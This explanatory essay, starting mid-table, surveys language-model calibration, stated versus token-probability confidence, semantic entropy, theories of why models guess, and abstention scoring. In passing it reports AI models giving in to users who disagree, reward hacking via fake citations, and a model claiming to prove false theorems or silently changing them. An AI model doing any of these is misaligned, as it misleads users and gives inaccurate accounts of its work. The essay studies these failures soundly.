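| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

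Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards, which is true of the sketches but not of the trivia quiz. On that quiz, people's estimates started out about right and became too pessimistic, while both Claude models' estimates moved closer to their real scores. In a second quiz, about an unnamed university, Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates improved again, but Claude Sonnet 3.7's got slightly worse.

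Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of doing a task, such as struggling to remember something, and that chatbots have no such experience. This would explain why ChatGPT and Gemini failed to lower their estimates, but not why they raised them. Perhaps they raised them because the conversation was full of their own plausible guesses and they had no feedback on those guesses. All of these models are now old, and the chatbots played the drawing game only 30 times each.

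### What post-training does to confidence

Earlier research was more encouraging about answer probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format. For open questions, they had a model propose an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true and read the probability it gave to "true". This worked better when the model first saw several of its own attempts. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would know the answer, but these predictions were poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

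OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that post-training had damaged the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe this as a general pattern in which models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but post-training hurts their calibration even when it improves their accuracy.

Some simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose that "true" is the right answer to 65% of the questions that look alike to a model, and that the model gives "true" a probability p. Pretraining penalises it by

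−[0.65 × ln(p) + 0.35 × ln(1 − p)]

This is lowest when p is exactly 65%, so pretraining rewards calibrated probabilities. Now suppose that post-training gives one point for each right answer. The average reward is

0.65 × p + 0.35 × (1 − p)

If a model earns one point for each correct answer and each claim has a 65% chance of being true, answering "true" every time earns an average of 0.65 points per question. Answering "true" only 65% of the time earns 0.545. Training on rewards therefore favours certainty even where the model has learned nothing new. Real post-training is more complicated, but this effect is consistent with what OpenAI found.

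The chat format may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an experiment in which chat models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's.

Developers now publish less about calibration. The same two researchers found no calibration results in public reports on nine recent models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

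If post-training makes a model's answer probabilities unreliable, asking the model for a percentage might work better. Studies comparing the two methods have reached opposite conclusions, likely because an answer's probability depends on the prompt used to measure it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the probability of the same answers after different prompts, using five open models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters each. The average was 15% after the question alone and 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and how likely it was to be correct.

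The change affected ranking too. The answer probabilities scored 57% on ranking after the bare question and 76% after the original prompt, so stated confidence, at 70%, did better than the first and worse than the second. A figure like the manager's 65% applies to a particular answer in a particular context, and shouldn't be treated as the model's fixed degree of belief in the advertising claim.

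### Hard questions and easy ones

Michael and colleagues compared the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with their accuracy. Across six sets of questions, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. The confidence figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers excluded 54 replies that hedged with phrases like "maybe" or "I'm not sure".

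The average also hides a difference between easy and hard questions. On multiple-choice science questions that they found easy, all the models except the smallest were underconfident. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where average accuracy was 58.6%, they were overconfident. People show the same pattern, which arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does. For example, a model that always gave 88% as its confidence would be overconfident on tests where it scored below 88% and underconfident where it scored above.

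To vary difficulty while keeping the subject the same, the researchers gave models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the age at death. The models then estimated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the truth, and the researchers checked these estimates against official life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average estimate was 34%, while the real probability was about 10%. For a margin of 20 years, their average estimate was 81%, and the real probability was 92%.

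Michael and colleagues found that the stated confidence of five reasoning models had an average correlation of 0.94 with the real probability, compared with 0.48 for six ordinary chat models. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models more consistent, cites studies in which training on rewards, which developers use to teach reasoning, made calibration worse. Both findings can be true, because Michael and colleagues compared different models, not the same model before and after training, and a model that can reason has an obvious advantage when the question involves calculating a probability.

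Models still have large calibration errors on the hardest questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* ranks models on 2,500 expert-level questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and other subjects. Each model gives an answer and states its confidence as a percentage. The calibration error is similar to ECE, but it is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, so large gaps count for more.

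The last column of this table adds a comparison that Scale Labs does not publish, the approximate error of a model with the same accuracy that claimed to be 100% sure every time:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always "100% sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy, autumn 2026 | 54.8% | 39 | 45 |
| Second-highest accuracy, autumn 2026 | 46.5% | 20 | 54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
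| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's percentages were hardly better than claiming certainty every time. The second-placed model, by contrast, had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20, so its average stated confidence can't have been above 67%. Hard questions therefore don't make large calibration errors unavoidable.

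Calibration errors have fallen a lot since the exam was first published in early 2025, when every model tested had an error above 80 and an accuracy below 10%. But higher accuracy could explain much of the fall, even if the models' confidence hadn't changed. A model whose stated confidence is always 94% has an error of 86 if it gets 8% of the questions right. If it gets 54.8% right, its error is 39, the same as the top model's.

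The exam also makes models look more overconfident than they are in everyday use, because its creators kept only questions that earlier models got wrong. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. According to the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, the research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. If so, a model that answered all of those questions correctly with 100% confidence would get a calibration error of about 30 percentage points.

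Professional exams are a more ordinary test, though these results come from older models. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, four chatbots answered 237 questions from China's nurse licensing exam and scored their own confidence. GPT-4o scored its confidence at 8 or higher on 232 answers. Four of the other five were wrong, so a low score was a useful warning. But GPT-4o made 71 mistakes in all, so someone who checked only its low-confidence answers would have missed 67.

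The probabilities the models assigned to their answers may have been a better guide to their accuracy than the percentages they stated. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that models typically stated at least 90% confidence on questions from a US medical exam, whether they were right or wrong. But their answer probabilities were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. Luo and colleagues also found that models choosing between real and altered neuroscience results were more often right when the difference in probability between the two was large.

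### Confidence in true and false claims

A model can be well calibrated on average and still miss most false claims. GPT-5 mini judged 80% of the 719 business hypotheses correctly, so it would have been perfectly calibrated if it had added "80% sure" to every verdict. Yet it was correct on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original studies hadn't supported. Assuming that the studies supported 80% of the hypotheses, a manager whose ideas were half bad would get correct verdicts on 56% of them, and "80% sure" would be 24 points too high.

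Studies should therefore report stated confidence separately for true and false claims, but few do, especially for scientific claims. Michael and colleagues came close to doing this when they gave models a set of question-and-answer pairs and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models were overconfident, as their average confidence was higher than 52%, the share of answers that were true.

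This is another form of the tendency to answer "true", but the average doesn't show how well the models separated true answers from false ones. A model with an average of 70% might have given 95% to the true answers and 43% to the false ones, which would be quite useful, or it might have given 70% to both.

Kim and Kang tested whether stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. They gave five small models either the correct answer to a question or another model's plausible wrong answer, without saying who had written it, and asked how confident they were in it as a percentage. The questions covered trivia, science and common misconceptions. Stated confidence barely differed between correct and wrong answers, and it tended to be higher for the models' own wrong answers.

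According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), some small chat models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. Larger models may do better, but a manager shouldn't take "95% sure" after a verdict of "true" as evidence that the verdict is right, because the model may say the same when it is wrong.

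### Measuring agreement by meaning

Agreement avoids the need to trust a stated percentage. It is easy to count when the answer is "true" or "false", but replies to an open question can differ in wording while meaning the same thing. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and co-authors used in 2024 to detect made-up answers, deals with this in four steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with random sampling.
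2. Have a language model compare the replies in pairs and judge whether each implies the other.
3. Put replies that imply each other into one group.
4. Calculate how evenly the replies are spread over the groups.

The last step uses the formula for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

entropy = −Σ P(g) × log₂ P(g)

Here P(g) is the share of replies in group g. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes predictive entropy as the starting point for methods that rely on repeated samples. Predictive entropy is the same calculation over every possible output, and semantic entropy applies the calculation to meanings.

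Suppose we ask a model ten times what kind of germ causes influenza. It replies "a virus" four times, "influenza is a viral infection" three times, "bacteria" twice and "it's bacterial" once. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the replies by meaning gives seven for viruses and three for bacteria, with an entropy of 0.88 bits. If all ten replies had meant "a virus", the entropy after grouping would be zero.

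The grouping can go wrong when replies differ only in how specific they are. "Feynman was born in Queens" implies that he was born in New York City, but the reverse isn't true. A strict two-way test would put these replies in separate groups and count the difference as uncertainty.

Later tests partly support using agreement as a measure. Kim and Kang cite a 2024 study in which agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence, although their own results give reason for caution about such comparisons. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that combines the two. It asks each question at least four times, takes the most common answer, and averages the confidence stated in the replies that gave that answer.

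Extra training to improve calibration reduced this method's calibration error from 17.6 points to 9.7 on the kinds of question used in training, and from 30.5 to 18.2 on other kinds. Even after the extra training, the model was slightly worse calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of question than it had been on familiar ones before it. Someone asking about an unusual scientific claim therefore can't count on the calibration that a developer measured on standard tests.

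Measuring agreement also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. If a model learned from its training text that a retracted finding is sound, it may say so in all ten replies, which gives an entropy of zero. This is a limit of the method's scope, since Farquhar and co-authors aimed it at arbitrary errors, which vary from one attempt to the next.

Asking GPT-5 mini the same question ten times would not have exposed most of its errors on the business hypotheses, since about 70% of its wrong answers came from hypotheses it got wrong all ten times. About 91% of its right answers also came from unanimous sets of ten. These published figures imply that using unanimity as the measure of confidence would rank a right answer above a wrong one only about 61% of the time, counting ties as half.

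Disagreement among a model's answers can come from a question that isn't specific enough, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Emotional advertising might increase purchase intent for perfume but not for printers, in which case a model could answer "true" or "false" depending on which product it assumed. A more specific question might resolve this kind of disagreement, whereas more training data wouldn't.

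### What people infer from an explanation

Most users decide how much to trust a model's answer by reading its explanation. They never see the answer's probability or ask the same question ten times. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge answers this way, using 301 participants and three models: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini. Participants read a question with a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right.

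People given the models' ordinary explanations had average ranking scores of 59% to 60%, only slightly better than guessing. The models' answer probabilities scored 75% to 78% on the same questions. The probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations left most of it out.

Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions and PaLM 2 on 50%. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have overestimated both. But that expectation can't explain the poor ranking scores, because raising every estimate by the same amount leaves the order unchanged.

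In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted answers more when the explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure", and least when it began "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made participants trust the answers more, but did not help them tell which ones were right. Their ranking score was 54% with long explanations and 57% when the reply gave no reasons, a difference small enough to be chance.

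Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its answer probability. They kept only the ratings of answers where the two matched, such as a low-probability answer that came with "I am not sure". In these ratings, people's trust was closer to the model's actual accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. This was a simulation based on existing ratings and models that are now old, but it suggests that developers could make chatbots' wording more informative without making the models more knowledgeable.

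The better wording did not make people's own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants read the model's answer before choosing their own, and they chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most of them knew little about the subjects and had only the model's explanation to judge by. But a manager who reads "I am not sure" can at least look for a published study before paying for the campaign.

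## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A chatbot that is unsure of an answer can also decline to give one, which researchers call abstention. If the marketing manager asks about emotional advertising, an "I don't know" wastes only a few seconds of her time, but a made-up "true" may lead her to pay for a campaign based on a guess.

### A guess, a well-founded error and a lie

A confident guess is an answer that a model gives without signs of doubt, despite having little basis for it. Take the false claim that *Acinonyx kurteni*, whose fossil was forged, is the earliest known cheetah. A model that learned this from the original paper and the news coverage, and never saw the retraction, has made an error on good grounds. A model that had never come across the species might produce the name because it sounds like a fossil cat, which would be a guess. The claim would be a lie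 only if the model had the information that the fossil was forged and made the claim to mislead someone.

A user sees the same sentence whether the model knows the answer or is guessing, but asking again sometimes exposes a guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. But a model can also give the same guess every time. If it has no information about a business hypothesis, it might always answer "true" because most published hypotheses succeed.

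In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) define a hallucination as a confident error, meaning wrong information given without a suitable warning. A correct guess therefore doesn't count, even though the model had no better reason for it than for a wrong one. The three authors call an error that a model makes with real confidence an "honest mistake", and think that only more knowledge can prevent it.

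### Why predicting text leads to errors

The best-known explanation for guessing comes from Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, who published it in September 2025 and revised it for *Nature* in 2026. They argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable even if the training text contains none, and that the usual grading then discourages answers such as "I don't know".

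The first half of the argument compares writing text with judging it. Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are random plausible falsehoods. A language model can take this test without any extra training. It calls a statement valid if the probability it gives that statement is above a cut-off, which is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that

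error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false, and the misclassification rate is how often it is wrong on the test. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off with the share of the training source that those statements make up.

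Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. (Leave out "I don't know" for now.) There are 364 false dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, which is just below it, so the model calls them all invalid. That is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the valid half, a misclassification rate of 50%. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero, and the bound is

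2 × 0.5 − 1/364 − 0 = 99.73%

The model's real error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%. The factor of 2 appears because only half the statements in the test are valid. A model that can't recognise any of the valid ones still gets half marks, but nearly everything it writes on the subject is false.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, names and titles. A model can still have a low error rate if the other term, δ, is large. In a talk about the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala says that a model could avoid hallucinating by always answering "I don't know". Such a model has a large δ because "I don't know" is far more common in its answers than in the training text, so the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

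Pretraining works against this escape. If the model gave the statements above the cut-off too much or too little total probability, scaling all their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, so training tends to push δ towards zero. Adding honest statements of ignorance to the training text wouldn't be enough, because the model would learn to abstain about as often as those statements appear and would still guess the rest of the time.

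### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears only once in the training data.

Facts that a model has seen only once matter because they indicate how many facts it has never seen, not because the model forgets them. The idea for this estimate came from Alan Turing. If 200 of 1,000 birthday notices are about people who appear in no other notice, the chance that the next notice will be about someone new is roughly 20%. A pretrained model that gives a date as often as the notices do will have to make up dates for people it has never seen, and will almost always be wrong.

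The exact bound subtracts corrections from the 20%:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. If δ is zero, the minimum error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with a million. With 10,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no useful minimum. The well-known claim that models must get 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% appear once in the training data is therefore an approximation for very large training sets.

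A model can also get close to this minimum for large collections. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated program that memorises every answer it has seen and, for the others, either abstains or picks at random. Its error rate is at most slightly above the share of facts seen once.

Rarity doesn't explain everything that models make up. Kalai and colleagues note that models have been notorious for inventing references, even though most books and articles are mentioned in several places, such as authors' web pages and other papers' references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Their theorem also doesn't cover errors that models copy from false training text, which is the obvious reason models repeat popular myths.

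### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but the researchers also argue that developers have a reason not to teach this, because they judge their models mainly by accuracy. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used tests they reviewed gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave a little.

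They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In one condition, the prompt contained only the question. In the other, it also told the model to make its best guess:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
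| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When given only the question, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

The remedy they propose is to charge for errors and to tell the model the price. If a model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points, a right one should earn 1, and abstaining should earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores on average

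p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 an error costs 3 points, so an answer that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and abstaining is better:

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Answer 60% likely to be right | Answer 80% likely | Answer 95% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
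| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

(The 2025 version of the paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

Accuracy scores clearly reward guessing. It is less clear whether they cause models to guess, because the researchers didn't train one model under each kind of grading and compare the results. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly notes that their analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them by experiment. GPT-5-mini also counts against a strong version of the claim that accuracy scores cause guessing, since it declined most of the questions and OpenAI released it while leaderboards still penalized declining.

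Other parts of post-training may also push models to guess, even without pressure from leaderboards. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models. Training on preferences between answers raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9 percentage points, with almost no change in accuracy.

### How much this explains about missed false claims

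The argument applies best to invented details, such as those in a made-up retraction notice. There are far more possible wrong versions of a notice than right ones, and the real notice may be a single short page. A model that can't distinguish the real details from others that are merely plausible will produce plausible ones.

A true-or-false question, by contrast, has one wrong answer for each right one, so |V|/|E| is 1 and the general bound drops to zero or below. The bound based on facts seen once fails for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions that don't allow abstention. With two options, a model's error rate is at least the misclassification rate of the best judge that can be built by applying a cut-off to the probabilities of a model of that type. In other words, models that can't tell right answers from wrong ones will give wrong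 ones. This is hardly surprising, and it takes for granted that a model can't tell a supported hypothesis from an unsupported one, which is the difficulty that most needs explaining.

The theorem also can't be used to predict which claims a model will get wrong. If 80% of the claims on a test are true, a program that answers "true" to everything gets 20% of the answers wrong. Used as a judge of answers, it also misclassifies 20%, so the bound holds exactly. The bound would also hold for a program whose errors were spread evenly over true and false claims. The theorem therefore can't explain why GPT-5 mini leaned so strongly towards "true".

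Grading can't explain much of that result either, because Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT for "true" or "false", and a model that followed the instruction had to pick one. Allowing abstention might have made matters worse. Suppose again that the original studies supported 80% of the hypotheses. GPT-5 mini's "true" verdicts were then right 82% of the time and its "false" verdicts 50% of the time. If each error lost 3 points, a model relying only on these averages should keep every "true" and abstain wherever it would have said "false". Its score would improve, but it would identify no unsupported hypotheses. It would abstain on the rest only if the penalty were higher, such as 9 points. A model that could better distinguish doubtful hypotheses from sound ones could do better, but GPT-5 mini seems to lack that ability.

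Models sometimes miss a false claim without guessing. A chatbot may correctly say what drives climate change, then give in when a user disagrees. It had a good basis for its first answer, so the theory of guessing doesn't describe this failure, though penalising errors might discourage it.

### Whether guessing is inevitable

Critics have mostly attacked the argument as too optimistic. In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that hallucination follows from the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots. In their view, a transformer models associations between tokens rather than the world, always has to continue the text, and has no internal signal that it lacks the facts. They argue that better incentives would change how often it guesses but not the cause, and that even an "I don't know" would only be more tokens that fit the context.

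"I don't know" is a string of tokens, like any right answer, and it is useful if the model produces it in the right places. The SimpleQA results suggest that GPT-5-mini did. When free to abstain, it was right on 43% of the questions it answered. Telling it to guess added answers to another 62% of the test's questions but raised overall accuracy by only 5.8 percentage points. Assuming the instruction didn't change its other answers much, only about 9% of the extra answers were right. A model with no usable signal of its own ignorance would have done about equally well on both groups. Ackermann and Emanuilov object that a low probability reflects a lack of precedent in the training text, not a recognition of ignorance, but detecting that lack is still very useful for deciding when to abstain.

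Their remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each claim against a database of facts and blocks it if the check fails. They report that it stopped every false answer in their tests. This is good evidence for checking answers against a database, but it doesn't show that training can't help. Also, no database lists the right verdict on an untested marketing hypothesis.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, use the theory of computation to argue that some errors are inevitable. In one proof, they list all possible models and all possible questions, pair each model with a question, and define the correct answer as something other than that model's answer. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong. Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan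 Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so any model that always answers must be wrong about infinitely many programs.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* had already given a counterexample to earlier arguments of this kind. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which says "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. The proofs and the counterexample partly address different things, because the halting proof covers only models that answer yes or no, and the first proof counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer whenever the definition requires it. The proofs establish that no model can answer everything correctly, but they don't establish that a model must guess when it doesn't know the answer.

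A more practical objection is that chatbots can now look things up. OpenAI's post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* answers that some questions will remain unanswerable however good the search is, and that a model graded only on accuracy still scores better by guessing when a search finds nothing.

### Telling models what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. Subtracting the published scores from one another gives the share of wrong answers, to within about a percentage point:

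| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The remedy removed many more wrong answers than right ones. It lowered all four models' accuracy but raised their scores when each error carried a 1-point penalty.

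When the prompt stated the penalty, the models abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than if they had never answered.

Moon tested whether smaller models follow such a rule at all, using 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt told them how likely to be right they had to be before answering. In half of the conditions, it also told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". The average rates of abstention on 500 questions were:

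| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line greatly changed how often the models abstained, while the threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the models abstained slightly less when the threshold was stricter. One model answered some questions at a high threshold that it had declined at a lower one, which is inconsistent unless its chance of being right had changed. The 91% is therefore misleading on its own, because it suggests that the consequences of errors strongly affect whether these models answer.

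Even telling the models how likely they were to be right didn't help much. Moon showed them one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but still barely changed their behaviour when they had to judge their own chances.

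Leading models evidently do better than this, since the four in the *Nature* study responded to the penalty. But in an earlier experiment that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it was supposed to answer anything it had at least a 10% chance of getting right. And Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it has to be before it answers.

### Training models to admit doubt

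Another approach is to reward honest confidence during training. Damani and co-authors proposed a way of doing this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model states a probability with its answer and earns

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, saying "60%" earns 0.36 on average and saying "95%" earns 0.24, so overstating confidence costs the model something. Honest confidence never earns less than zero on average, however, so a model trained this way has no reason to abstain if abstaining earns nothing. It learns to label its guesses, not to withhold them.

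In one attempt at related training, Moon used examples to train OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, to state a confidence that matched its estimated chance of being right. Two of the three trained versions gave 29% as their confidence for about 99% of their answers. This reduced their overconfidence but did not help users tell which answers to trust. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use a range of percentages.

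In another experiment, OLMo 3 was trained to decide whether to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. It then answered 31% of new questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. After training at four thresholds, it did answer more questions at lower thresholds, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, the model answered 93% of the questions. It had apparently learned to abstain only in response to a particular kind of prompt.

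Moon also tried leaving the decision to separate software. The models always answered, then judged whether their answers were correct. The software converted each judgement into a probability and withheld the answer if the probability was too low. At a threshold of 0.5, it released answers to 46% of the questions, and 71% of those answers were right. Telling the models that they could say "I abstain" had produced answers to only 7% of the questions. But setting up the conversion requires questions with known answers, and it didn't always work on other questions. When Moon set it up on general trivia and applied it to a second collection of questions, at a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than never answering. A company that tuned such a filter on textbook science could have the same problem with questions about new research.

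### Current models and the cost of silence

The latest models differ widely in how often they guess. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test run by the company Artificial Analysis, adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives none for refusals. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't get right. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, this rate is as low as 4% for two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%.

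A model that knows little can still get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate needs to be read alongside accuracy. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, ranks third for low hallucination, with a rate of 8%.

A model can also be highly accurate and still guess often. In an earlier edition of the same rankings, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 67%, the highest at the time, and an overall score of 43. If the overall score is right answers minus wrong ones, the model got about 24% of the questions wrong and declined only 9%, so its hallucination rate would be about 73%.

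Gemini 4's low rate differs sharply from the behavior of Gemini 3 Pro, which declined only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions, though the tests are different. This suggests that a developer can largely stop a model from guessing at facts. But when asked for a proof, Gemini 4 Argon often claimed to prove false theorems or changed them without saying so. Training a model to admit that it doesn't know a name or a date evidently doesn't teach it to admit that it can't prove a theorem.

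A model that can't tell exactly which of its answers are wrong will also withhold some right ones when it abstains. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and ranks right answers above wrong ones 71% of the time, a rate they consider typical. Cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. If both error rates are shares of the whole test, then out of 1,000 questions the user would get 360 right answers instead of 750, and 50 wrong ones instead of 250. The other 590 questions would go unanswered, and about one in eight of the answers given would still be wrong. If the model ranked right answers above wrong ones 85% of the time, it would lose about 28% of its right answers. The loss would become negligible only at 95% or more, which they say no method has reached on knowledge-heavy questions.

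They would rather have the model answer and say how unsure it is. "I am confident" should mean that it would probably give the same answer again, and "I am uncertain" that it might well contradict itself. This requires less of a model than knowing when it is wrong, and the manager would still benefit from good hunches. But it wouldn't help with errors that a model repeats every time, since GPT-5 mini could have honestly written "I am confident" next to every verdict that it got wrong ten times out of ten.

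### When nobody knows

When a model says "I don't know", it is describing its own knowledge, but "Nobody knows yet" is a claim about the evidence and can be wrong. If a user asks whether tropical cyclones have become more frequent over the past century, "Nobody knows yet" is correct, because the evidence doesn't settle the question. The same reply may sound modest, but it is false if the user asks whether carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change.

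Tests of guessing seldom distinguish what a model doesn't know from what nobody knows. SimpleQA and the questions in Moon's experiments have definite answers, so "nobody knows" would never be right, and Yona and colleagues explicitly exclude contested claims. AbstentionBench, which Moon describes as a test of abstention on unanswerable questions, comes closer. Yona and colleagues cite it as evidence that reasoning makes models worse at abstaining, perhaps because training rewards them for continuing until they reach an answer. But a question can be unanswerable because it leaves out a detail, and a model can notice that without knowing the state of research.

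Moon cites an experiment in which adding an "Unknown" option made models abstain too often on true-or-false questions. Adding "undecided" to a true-or-false test therefore wouldn't be enough to make it fair. A fair test would also mix undecided claims with settled true and settled false ones, and count "undecided" as an error on the settled claims.

The scoring rule would also need to change. A model that gives the cyclone claim a 50% chance of being true should never answer "true" or "false" when a wrong answer loses 3 points. If "undecided" counts only as abstaining, the model gets no points for having learned what the experts concluded. If "undecided" counts as an answer, a model that is 90% sure it is the experts' verdict should give it, and can expect to score 0.6.
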